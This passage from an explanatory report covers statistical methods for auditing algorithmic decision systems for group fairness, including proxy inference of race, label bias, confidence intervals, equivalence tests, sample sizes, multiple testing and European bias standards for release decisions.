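A trusted third party can help if another body already holds the information. A bank could send its decisions to a statistics office, which would match them to its own records of ethnicity and return only the rates for each group. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes this as more reliable than guessing and notes that UK government work has recommended it. But the two files need a common identifier, which they often lack. People who move often or spell their names in several ways are harder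 to match, so this method can also leave out more people from some groups than from others.

The third option is to infer the group. The standard US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census tables of surnames with the make-up of neighbourhoods:

P(group | surname, area) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and Black people are four times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's area. The method then gives the applicant an 80 percent probability of being Black. US regulators used it in the case that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

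The method depends on names and addresses that differ between groups. *$\ell$BISG* (2026) extends it to places without detailed surname tables by using lists of names typical of each group, and applies it to religious sects in Lebanon. Such methods are unlikely to work for disability, because a surname gives almost no information about it. For image software, some researchers record visible skin type instead of inferring ethnicity, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes. This makes sense when skin type causes the errors, but skin type is a different characteristic from ethnicity.

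### How wrong group records distort a gap

Suppose a system flags 200 of 1,000 people in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B, so that the true gap is 10 percentage points. Now suppose that 200 people in each group, or 20 percent, carry the wrong group record. The measured gap depends on who they are:

| People with a wrong group record | Flagged in recorded group A | Flagged in recorded group B | Measured gap |
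|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 | 10 points |
| 200 per group, at random | 180 | 120 | 6 points |
| 200 per group, including 10 flagged people from A and 40 from B | 230 | 70 | 16 points |
| 200 per group, including 80 flagged people from A and 10 from B | 130 | 170 | −4 points |

Random errors mix the groups and make them look more alike. With two groups, the measured gap is

true gap × (share of recorded A who belong to A + share of recorded B who belong to B − 1)

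which here is 10 × (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 6. The loss is much worse for a small minority. If group B made up only 10 percent of the population and the same 20 percent of records were wrong, most people recorded as B would really belong to A, and a gap of 10 points would shrink to less than 3. With more than two groups, even errors unrelated to the outcome can push a single comparison either way, an exception that epidemiologists know from their own field, according to *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*.

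In the last two rows, the errors are related to the outcome. If the proxy relies on addresses and the system flags many people in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to group A, flagged members of B who live there are likely to be counted as A, and the gap could grow to 16 points. If many flagged members of A conceal their origin in a survey, the gap could reverse. Both results are possible with the same overall error rate of 20 percent, so we can learn little from a proxy's accuracy alone about whether the measured gap is right.

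Xin and colleagues compared a proxy for race with self-reported race for about 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They used a version of BISG that also uses first names, and put each voter in the most likely group. This method classed about a third of Black voters as white. The researchers then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and sex. By self-reported race, the monthly premium was $2.66 higher for Black voters than for white voters. Mixing the groups would by itself have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with the proxy was $3.42. Even after adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment, the proxy overstated the gap, at $2.27 instead of $1.74.

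This is probably because premiums and the method's errors both depend on where people live. The method makes different mistakes in ZIP codes where one group predominates, and premiums also differ there. Using addresses to infer group membership is therefore particularly risky for insurance. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) discusses using surnames alone when location causes this problem, which makes the estimates less precise but avoids this source of bias.

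McCartan and colleagues found a large error in the opposite direction. Among North Carolina voters, the gap between Black and white registration as Democrats was 54.6 points, but the most popular BISG-based method estimated it at 24.1. That method counts someone with an 80 percent probability of being Black as 0.8 of a Black voter and 0.2 of a white voter. It works if race is unrelated to the outcome among people who share a surname and an area. But if Black voters are more likely to be Democrats than white voters with the same surname and area, the method credits some of their registrations to white voters.

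Their correction instead assumes that surname has no further connection with the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. It produced an estimate of 48.5 points, far closer to the truth. The assumption fails if the decision-maker reacts to the name itself, as a prejudiced recruiter might. It can also fail when a category is too broad. For example, the census category "Asian" includes people of Indian and Vietnamese descent, whose surnames and average incomes differ.

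Other recent work confirms that a proxy can be adequate for one comparison and useless for another. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) used only a proxy to audit income gaps between groups in a well-known dataset. It estimated one gap at 0.034, close to the true 0.028, but its estimates of two others were far off. Developers also cannot rely on a proxy to remove a gap, because *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that equal treatment of the inferred groups does not imply equal treatment of the real ones. In the example above, the measured gap would be zero if the wrong records included 60 flagged people from A and 10 from B.

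### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Kallus and colleagues prove that no amount of data will fix this unless the proxy predicts either the group or the outcome perfectly, or the analyst is willing to make strong assumptions. They propose reporting every gap that is compatible with the data. In a neighbourhood where a share a of the residents belongs to group A and the system flags a share f, the share who both belong to A and are flagged must satisfy

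max(0, a + f − 1) ≤ share in A and flagged ≤ min(a, f)

Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 people each. In the first, 900 people belong to group A and 100 to group B, and the system flags 300. Between 200 and 300 of those flagged must belong to A, since only 100 residents do not. In the second, 100 people belong to A and 900 to B, and the system flags 100, of whom between 0 and 100 belong to A. In total, the system has flagged between 200 and 400 of the 1,000 people in A, and the rest of its 400 flags went to B. The gap between the two groups' flag rates is therefore between 0 and 40 percentage points. Dividing each neighbourhood's flags in proportion to its population would give a single figure of 16 points, which looks far more certain than it is.

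The range narrows as the proxy improves. If one neighbourhood were 99 percent A and the other 99 percent B, with the numbers of flags unchanged, the gap would be between 18 and 22 points.

In a sample of 14,903 US mortgage applications, Kallus and colleagues used county and income as proxies for race. Their estimated ranges for the racial gap in approval rates all contained the true gap, but they were wide, and none ruled out a gap of zero. The method worked better on a formula for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. With genetic variants as the proxy, it showed that the formula was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who did. But a hospital that uses genetic data instead of asking patients about their ethnicity still intrudes on their privacy.

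*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a bank that knows its customers' savings and occupations and has census figures on occupation and ethnicity. In 25,000 simulated cases, the range always contained the true value. The paper also suggests using the average of the range as an estimate. For the impact ratio, this estimate's error averaged −0.01 but had a spread of 0.41, about twice the distance between equality and the four-fifths threshold, so a bank that relied on it could easily pass or fail by chance. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially as variables are added.

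### When the label is wrong

Even with perfect group data, a check can fail if the label records a past decision rather than the true outcome. If caseworkers wrongly marked honest applicants as worth investigating, and a system trained on their files flags the same people, the check will count them as true positives.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows how corrupted labels can hide a growing fairness gap in software that outlines regions in photographs. As the researchers raised label corruption from 50 to 75 percent, the gap measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, an apparent improvement, while the gap measured against clean labels rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

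Collecting more data on a disadvantaged group does not solve label bias if the new labels are biased in the same way. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones before training, and found that this harmed fairness considerably more than under-representation did. Fairness constraints that use the biased labels do not solve the problem either. All of them failed in the lending simulations of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). Withholding the protected characteristic from the model helped, but only because nothing else in the simulated data was connected with it.

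An organisation also often learns the outcome only for the people it selected. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from a group, approves 600, and 540 of these borrowers repay. The bank can calculate that 90 percent of its approvals were right, but not what share of creditworthy applicants it approved, because it never learns whether the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. That share could be anywhere from 57 percent (540 out of 940), if all 400 would have repaid, to 100 percent, if none would have.

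The bank could learn more by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, though some of those loans would go bad. A benefits office could investigate a random sample of unflagged files, but this burdens people whom nobody suspects. If it doesn't, it has to choose a measure that needs outcomes only for the flagged files. Amsterdam's measure, the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of their whole group, meets this requirement, while an ordinary false positive rate also requires the number of unflagged applicants who had done nothing wrong.

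### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial tool that US health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess roughly 200 million people a year. The tool in the study did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

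The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, and linked them to diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

The tool predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as transport and work, and to worse relations with doctors. A tool that predicts costs correctly will therefore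 underestimate how ill Black patients are.

To estimate the effect on admission to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The highest-risk group was 14 percent Black when the model predicted total cost, 21 percent when it predicted avoidable cost, and 27 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The model trained on conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model. Human review had corrected little, as the patients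 whom doctors enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the programme had drawn patients at random at each score level.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A trial label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

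The number of recorded conditions is also an imperfect label, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. This would make the true gap even larger than the measured one. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed the problem with laboratory results and vital signs, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. But the tool's owner could have run every check against cost and found almost nothing wrong. To find the gap, someone had to question whether cost was the right target and then obtain separate data on health.

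### Assuming error rates and reporting a range

When no better label is available, an analyst can use the epidemiologists' quantitative bias analysis to work out how far the known one might mislead, and report a range instead of a single gap. Smart Check's original false positive rates, which were about 18 points apart, can serve as an example. Suppose that, for every 100 applicants in each group, investigators had misjudged up to 10 percent of the 21 apparently correct flags in the Dutch group and up to 20 percent of the 35 in the non-Dutch group. Moving the misjudged cases to the false positives gives

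Dutch rate: between 14/53 = 26 percent and 16.1/55.1 = 29 percent

non-Dutch rate: between 18/41 = 44 percent and 25/48 = 52 percent

The gap is then between about 15 and 26 points. The analyst should also allow for investigators' mistakes about applicants the program did not flag. If they had misjudged 20 percent of the 24 non-Dutch applicants the program supposedly missed, and nobody else, the non-Dutch rate would fall to 39 percent and the gap would narrow to 13 points.

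The range is only as reliable as the assumed error rates. The best source for these rates is a validation study, in which a second investigator reviews a random sample of files without knowing the first decision or the applicant's group. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* uses this approach for hepatitis C, estimating how often the diagnostic code in a patient's record is wrong and then adjusting the results. Error rates may also differ between groups. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* runs its analysis first with errors unrelated to health and then with errors related to it, which would also be a sensible order for a fairness check.

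Epidemiologists often replace the two extremes with a probability distribution. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* assumed that medical records captured between 75 and 95 percent of true cases of stress, and recomputed its result 20,000 times with values drawn from that range. It also calculated how much stress would have to go undocumented to hide a real effect of a given size. This second calculation is especially useful for a release gate. If Amsterdam had set a tolerance of 20 points, Smart Check would have passed on the recorded labels, but failed if investigators had misjudged two of the 35 apparently correct flags in the non-Dutch group.

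### Should organisations collect the sensitive data?

Collecting data on ethnicity, religion or disability creates records that someone can misuse or leak, and a caseworker who can see an applicant's religion can discriminate on that basis. For these reasons, some laws forbid collection, and Ramineni and colleagues try to manage without it. The people most at risk from an unfair system may also have the most reason to distrust the organisation asking for the data.

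The opposing argument is that an organisation cannot correct a gap it has not measured. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the problem with the cost label only because patients had told the hospital their race. Leaving race out of the tool's inputs had not prevented the problem, and without records of patients' race, the tool would have continued to look fair.

Proxies raise the privacy problem too. An organisation that infers ethnicity from surnames still creates a sensitive record about each customer without asking them, and the record is often wrong. Making the inference more accurate brings it closer to collecting the characteristic itself.

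The argument for collecting data on group membership is therefore stronger, at least for high-risk systems, but it does not justify putting everyone's ethnicity in the case file. A fairness check needs the data only for testing. Where the law permits it, an organisation can ask a sample of people, explain the purpose, and have a separate body hold the answers and release only group totals. Some people will still refuse, and the organisation can then report how small or large the gaps between groups could be, given the missing answers.

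## How many cases does a test need?

Even with correct labels and complete group records, a test covers a limited number of people, and a different batch of applicants would give slightly different rates. In the city example, the system wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct applicants in each group. On the next month's applicants, the same system might produce rates of 9 and 12 percent by chance. Because of this variation, called sampling error, a small test can show a gap in a fair system or no gap in an unfair one.

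### Reading a confidence interval

A confidence interval gives the range of true gaps that are reasonably compatible with the data. For a difference between two rates a and b, measured on n_a and n_b people, the usual 95 percent interval is

(a − b) ± 1.96 × √( a(1 − a)/n_a + b(1 − b)/n_b )

Suppose the city has only 200 correct applicants in each group, and the system wrongly flags 20 of them in each. The measured gap is zero, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points. The groups' false positive rates may be equal, or one may be 5 points higher. If the city repeated the test many times and sampling error were the only error, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true gap. Wrong labels or a poor proxy can shift the whole interval away from it.

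For a ratio, analysts work with logarithms and convert both ends back afterwards:

ln(b/a) ± 1.96 × √( (1 − a)/(a × n_a) + (1 − b)/(b × n_b) )

The city's system flagged 240 of 1,000 people in group A and 170 of 1,000 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.71. The interval is 0.59 to 0.84, so even 1,000 people per group are too few to tell whether the true ratio is below four-fifths. With 100 people per group and the same rates, the interval would be 0.41 to 1.24.

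These formulas are unreliable for very small groups. If the system flags none of 20 people, the first formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval would run from 0 to 16 percent. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, uses this interval for rates of this kind.

Many fairness reports leave out the interval and compare the measured gap with a fixed limit, which can give unstable results. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the Broward County data and repeated the analysis on 20 random splits. For one small group, the measured gap exceeded a 10-point limit in roughly half of the splits. Their own test, which allows for sampling error, found no violation in any of them. But this is weak evidence that the model treated the group fairly, because a test on so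 few people can miss even a large gap.

### Does someone have to prove the gap or its absence?

A difference test assumes there is no gap. A system fails only if the data are inconsistent with this assumption, usually because the 95 percent interval for the gap excludes zero. The gap is then called statistically significant. An owner who tests few people gets a wide interval, so the system is more likely to pass.

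An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance. A system passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance. Analysts normally use a 90 percent interval, which amounts to two tests at the 5 percent level, one in each direction.

The table shows how often a system would pass each test, with a tolerance of 2 points. The unfair system has a false positive rate of 10 percent in one group and 15 percent in the other, and the fair system has a rate of 10 percent in both.

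| Correct applicants per group | Unfair system passes the difference test | Fair system passes the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 67% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 0% |
| 2,000 | under 1% | 36% |
| 3,900 | under 1% | 81% |

A system with these error rates needs at least about 1,200 correct applicants per group to pass the equivalence test. With fewer, the interval is wider than the tolerance, so the system cannot pass even if the measured gap is zero.

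Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that the firm should have to prove compliance because it controls the system. Under their rule, a system passes if the interval lies entirely within the tolerance, fails if it lies entirely outside, and otherwise receives a verdict of insufficient information. That verdict is not a pass and should lead to more data collection. For a four-fifths limit on a ratio, the permitted range is 0.80 to 1.25, or −0.223 to +0.223 for the ratio's natural logarithm.

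The healthcare company Anterior applied a similar rule to its own software, which recommends that an insurer approve a treatment or pass the request to a human reviewer. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) set a tolerance of 5 points for the gap in total error rates. With 6,505 cases, the interval for the gap between women and men ran from −1.7 to +0.7 points, well within the tolerance. The clinical documents stated the patient's race in only 920 of the 7,166 cases, and the interval for race ran from −4.8 to +3.7 points, also within the tolerance. But once the researchers allowed for differences in the medical guidelines that applied, the intervals extended slightly beyond 5 points, and they called the result inconclusive.

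Equivalence tests hold back fair systems whose owners cannot find enough people to test. They are also unsuitable for proving that a system is unfair, since a system may fail only because there were too few data. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) recommends that outside auditors test whether the gap exceeds the tolerance, so that a positive result means the system is unfair. It suggests that a company's internal testers may prefer to reverse the hypotheses.

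An outside auditor also has to balance missed violations against false alarms. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose one kind of test for certifying a violation and another for early warning. If a system's gap exactly equals the tolerance, which is still acceptable, then in large samples the certification test would flag it 5 percent of the time. The more sensitive of their two early-warning tests would flag it about 13 percent of the time at the settings they use. Passing these tests does not show that a system is fair, and a system tested on only a few people will usually pass both kinds. A release gate therefore needs an equivalence test if a pass is to count as evidence of fairness.

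### Calculating the sample size

The power of a test is the probability that it detects what the tester hopes to show, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. For an equivalence test of a system with the same error rate p in both groups, the number of relevant people per group is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.28)² / tolerance²

Using 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly passing a system to 5 percent, and using 1.28 gives a fair system an 80 percent chance of passing. With an error rate of 10 percent and a tolerance of 2 points, the test needs 0.18 × 8.56 / 0.0004, or roughly 3,900 correct applicants per group. Because the tolerance is squared, halving it to 1 point raises the number to about 15,400, and raising it to 5 points lowers the number to about 620.

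The formula assumes that the true gap is zero. The closer the true gap is to the limit, the more cases the test needs. If the rates were really 10 and 11 percent, the system would be within a tolerance of 2 points, but the city would need about 11,600 correct applicants per group to show it.

Only people with the relevant outcome count towards these totals. To show that false negative rates of 20 percent differ by less than 2 points, the city would need about 6,900 applicants in each group who had made a mistake. Only one in ten applicants in group B makes a mistake, so the city would have to check about 69,000 applications from that group alone. Singh and colleagues found a smaller difference of the same kind in a model that predicts income. Auditing its true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as auditing its selection rates.

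The groups do not have to be the same size. Singh and colleagues recommend dividing the sample in proportion to how variable the measure is in each group. For the false negative rates in the city example, 59 percent of the sample should come from group B, since so few of its members made a mistake. This reduces the total sample by only about 3 percent, so the exact split does not matter much.

In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) simulated tests that compare how well a model ranks students in two groups, and concluded that many fairness studies in education are probably too small. With 1,000 students, split equally between the groups, a test reached 80 percent power only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Even 2,000 students were far too few to detect a difference of 0.05, and too few to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably if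 one group, or one outcome, made up 90 percent of the data.

Choosing a more powerful test can partly make up for limited data. *FairTree* (2026) compared two ways of detecting a difference in a model's errors, using simulated samples of 500 people. One had high power even when the smaller group made up 20 percent of the sample, while the other had low power whatever the split.

### When a trivial gap is statistically significant

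Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Suppose a national agency tests a system on 200,000 correct applicants per group and finds false positive rates of 10.0 and 10.3 percent. The 95 percent interval for the gap is about 0.1 to 0.5 points. It excludes zero, so the system fails the difference test, although few people would object to a gap of this size. The system passes the equivalence test with a tolerance of 2 points. Statistical significance shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, so someone still has to judge whether the gap is large enough to matter.

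Huang and Hooker separated the two questions in an analysis of price quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers. They tested whether local accident costs, which insurers may legitimately use, partly stood in for race. They measured how much the apparent effect of those costs on premiums changed once they also accounted for whether most residents of a ZIP code were non-white. The change was statistically significant for all 34 insurers, but for only 16 did it exceed 10 percent, the minimum they had set for a meaningful change. With the standard formula for the margin of error, none of the 34 changes would have been significant. That formula greatly overstates the uncertainty here because it assumes the two calculations are independent, when both use the same prices.

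More cases help only if the test makes the right comparison. If it doesn't, a larger sample can make the test more likely to flag a fair system. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) simulated cities in which decisions were fair but legitimate differences between people clustered by place. A test that ignored the clustering wrongly flagged 11 percent of the cities when each had 400 cases, 16 percent with 800 and 21 percent with 1,600. The rate stayed at around 5 percent for a test that described the legitimate differences correctly.

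### Small and intersecting groups

Suppose the city wants to know how its system treats older disabled women. If half of 10,000 applicants are women, a fifth are over 60 and a tenth are disabled, and these traits are unrelated, only 100 applicants are in all three groups. If the base rate is 10 percent, about 90 of them will have made no mistake. The margin of error on their false positive rate alone is about 6 points.

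Comparing older disabled women with all other applicants helps a little, because the rate for such a large group is known almost exactly. The equivalence test with a tolerance of 2 points would then need about 1,900 correct applicants who are older disabled women. To find them by random sampling, the city would have to test more than 210,000 applicants. It could recruit more people from the group, but a smaller city may not have enough.

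Some groups are too small for a difference test to show that a system disadvantages them. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if a lender rejects 90 percent of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members for a disadvantage to be statistically significant, even if the lender rejects all of them. Smaller groups would pass a difference test and fail an equivalence test with any reasonable tolerance, regardless of how the lender treats them.

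Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, found the same problem with artificial patient data for 16 medical predictions. The gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 points but was not statistically significant for any of the 16. The smallest age group contained so few patients with the predicted outcome that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. A reader could easily have mistaken this result for evidence that the models treated age groups equally. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap next to the measured one.

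Even a very large dataset can include too few people from some groups to test them reliably. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) used records of more than 250,000 intensive-care admissions to compare two models that predict death in hospital. It looked for patient groups in which the models differed in accuracy. It did not test whether either model was unfair, but the statistical problem is the same. Of 158 patient groups, nine showed a difference distinguishable from a minimum set in advance. Only one of these nine, all patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough for adequate statistical power. Cardiac patients aged 80 and over had the highest estimate on the study's index of vulnerability, but there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

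### Testing many groups at once

Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a system treats everyone alike and the city runs 20 independent difference tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64 percent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Each group then has to reach a level of 0.25 percent. As *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) explains, this keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent. But the city will miss more real gaps. With 200 correct applicants per group and error rates around 10 percent, a measured gap would have to reach about 9 points instead of 6 to count as significant. Detecting a given gap with 80 percent power would take almost twice as many people.

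The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it controls the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the system treats the groups alike. The p-value in position k has a limit of 0.05 × k / (number of tests). The analyst finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that group and all those before it. In this example with 20 tests, the other 15 p-values are all above 0.05:

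| Position | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

Bonferroni flags one group and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. Some of those four may be false alarms, which is acceptable if a flag only leads to further investigation. Intersecting groups also overlap, since an older disabled woman belongs to the groups "women" and "disabled women" too. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that Benjamini–Hochberg still works in large samples with overlapping groups if the measure has only two possible values for each person, such as whether or not the AI system wrongly flagged them.

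If a release gate uses difference tests, both corrections make it easier for an unfair system to pass, so an owner could benefit from adding irrelevant groups to the list. Equivalence tests need no correction if the system has to pass for every group, because an unfair system would have to pass the test for the group it treats unfairly, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. However, a fair system becomes more likely to fail as groups are added. If each of 20 independent tests has 80 percent power, a perfectly fair system has only about a 1 percent chance of passing them all. To raise this to 80 percent, the city would need about 7,900 correct applicants per group instead of 3,900.

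Another approach combines all the groups into one figure. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds each subgroup's confidence interval into the measure of its gap, then averages the results. This reduces the influence of random variation in tiny groups, but an average can hide a serious problem in one group.

### Borrowing information from other groups

A model that pools information across groups produces steadier estimates for the small ones by moving them towards the average of similar groups:

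pooled estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

The weight w is larger when the group has more members or when true rates vary more between groups. Suppose the system wrongly flags 6 of 20 older disabled women, or 30 percent, while the average across groups is 10 percent. If true rates typically differ from the average by about 5 percentage points, w is about 0.36 and the pooled estimate is 17 percent. With 200 women and the same measured rate, w would be about 0.85 and the estimate 27 percent.

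Pooling makes it less likely that a few unlucky cases will look like discrimination. But if the system fails older disabled women in a way that affects no other group, pooling hides much of the problem because there are so few of them. Adu Bonsu used the method only as a secondary analysis, which seems sensible.

The Bayesian method that Ferrara and colleagues use for small groups has a similar drawback, although it does not use data from other groups. It combines the data with a prior, an assumption about which rates are plausible before anyone has seen the data. Their default prior treats all rates as equally plausible, but it can still strongly affect the estimate for a small group. If the system flags none of five people, the estimated rate is 14 percent. If it flags none of 500, the estimate is 0.2 percent, and the prior hardly matters. An analyst who uses either method for a release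 decision should therefore also report the raw counts and show how the result changes under other reasonable assumptions.

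## How does a measured gap become a decision to release or hold back?

An owner can measure a gap of 3 percentage points precisely and still not know whether to release the system. Someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, what happens if the gap is larger, and who may make an exception. An owner who leaves these decisions until after the test will be tempted to accept whatever gap was measured.

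Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a standard on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283. According to the German standards institute's page on the draft, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (DIN, 2026), it covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system and bias from the design of the algorithm. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026), a commentary that describes the draft's main rules, reports that it opened for public comment in October 2026. The final standard could carry considerable legal weight because, as Davis and Schmidt (2025) explain in *Standardised bias*, the AI Act presumes that a provider complies if it follows an officially recognised standard.

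The text may still change. A companion standard on quality management failed its first vote and attracted 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to publish. The EU nevertheless officially recognised that standard in October 2026.

An international specification already covers much of the same material. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) sets out what an organisation should do from planning a system to disposing of it. CEN approved the finished specification in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years.

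### Groups, measures and tolerances

The first step is to list the groups that the system might harm. Under prEN 18283, providers start from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, language, religion, disability and age. ISO/IEC adds that an organisation must consider groups at risk even if the data do not identify their members, and notes that such a group can consist of people who belong to several other groups at once. For a benefits system, the list might include people who read the official language poorly, since they are more likely to make innocent mistakes on a form.

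The provider then chooses a measure for each risk and justifies the choice. According to Napolitano, the European draft acknowledges that no system can do best on every measure at once. This matters when the provider sets tolerances for several measures. In the city example, the error rates were equal in both groups but precision differed by 20 points. If the city allowed a gap of 2 points in false positive rates and 5 in precision, this system would fail, and only a much more accurate one could pass. The city should find this out before the test, or it will have to relax one of the limits afterwards.

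Both documents require the provider to set its tolerances before testing. Smart Check shows why. Its original version had a gap of 4 points on Amsterdam's preferred measure, the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group, but a gap of 18 points in false positive rates. After seeing both figures, an official could have chosen the first measure, set a tolerance of 5 points and passed the system. Nothing suggests that Amsterdam did this, but a tolerance written down in advance would let an outsider rule it out.

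ISO/IEC also requires an organisation to justify its acceptance criteria in writing and make them testable. Criteria that concern the system's outputs must be expressed as numbers, such as a maximum false positive or false negative rate. The organisation must also explain any difference in how well the system works for different groups, and decide whether its criteria permit that difference. The specification sets no maximum for the difference.

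One way to choose a tolerance is to work out how many people it could affect. If a city handles 20,000 correct applications a year from one group, a tolerance of 2 percentage points allows up to 400 additional needless investigations of that group each year. This may be tolerable if an investigation means sending in one more bank statement, but not if it stops someone's rent money for six weeks. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a companion draft, similarly defines risk by both the probability of harm and its severity.

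Under prEN 18283, the provider records the groups, measures, reasons and tolerances in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. An inspector can then compare the test results with what the provider promised beforehand.

### Testing the version that will be released

A test result applies only to the version of the system tested, including its decision threshold. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 of the 1,000 applicants who should not be flagged in each of two groups. Another 20 of these applicants in group A and 60 in group B score just below the threshold. If a manager lowers the threshold enough to flag them too, the false positive rates rise to 12 percent for group A and 16 percent for group B. The gap grows from zero to 4 percentage points even though the model hasn't changed.

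The ISO/IEC specification distinguishes three kinds of test. An organisation first examines the data without running the model, for instance to see whether some groups have more missing values. It then runs the model, and finally the whole system, including the screens that staff use. The last test is necessary because people can also introduce bias, for example by relying too heavily on the system's output. If the training data do not show each person's group but the available data make it identifiable, the specification requires the organisation to add it to each record as separate information. A lender can then test for a gap between women and men even if its model does not use sex as an input.

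The European draft requires tests of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. Suppose the city's system wrongly flags 10 percent of correct applicants in each group, so it passes the output test. An employee then reviews each flag and decides whether to investigate. If employees drop half of the wrong flags in group A but only a fifth in group B, 5 percent of correct applicants in A and 8 percent in B face an investigation. This 3-point gap exceeds a tolerance of 2 points, so the system would fail an outcome test even though it passed the output test.

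The weaker rule has a practical reason. A provider can measure outputs on old files, but it can measure outcomes only if staff work with the system, either in a trial or on real applicants. ISO/IEC also asks for tests with realistic users only "to the extent possible". Still, a trial in which caseworkers process past files while seeing the system's flags would reveal the problem in this example without affecting any applicant. Providers of high-risk systems that advise people should have to give a good reason for omitting such a trial.

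According to Napolitano, prEN 18283 puts the burden of proof on the provider, whose tests have to show that the system is acceptable. An equivalence test would meet this requirement, but a difference test would not.

### Pass, repair, restrict or reject

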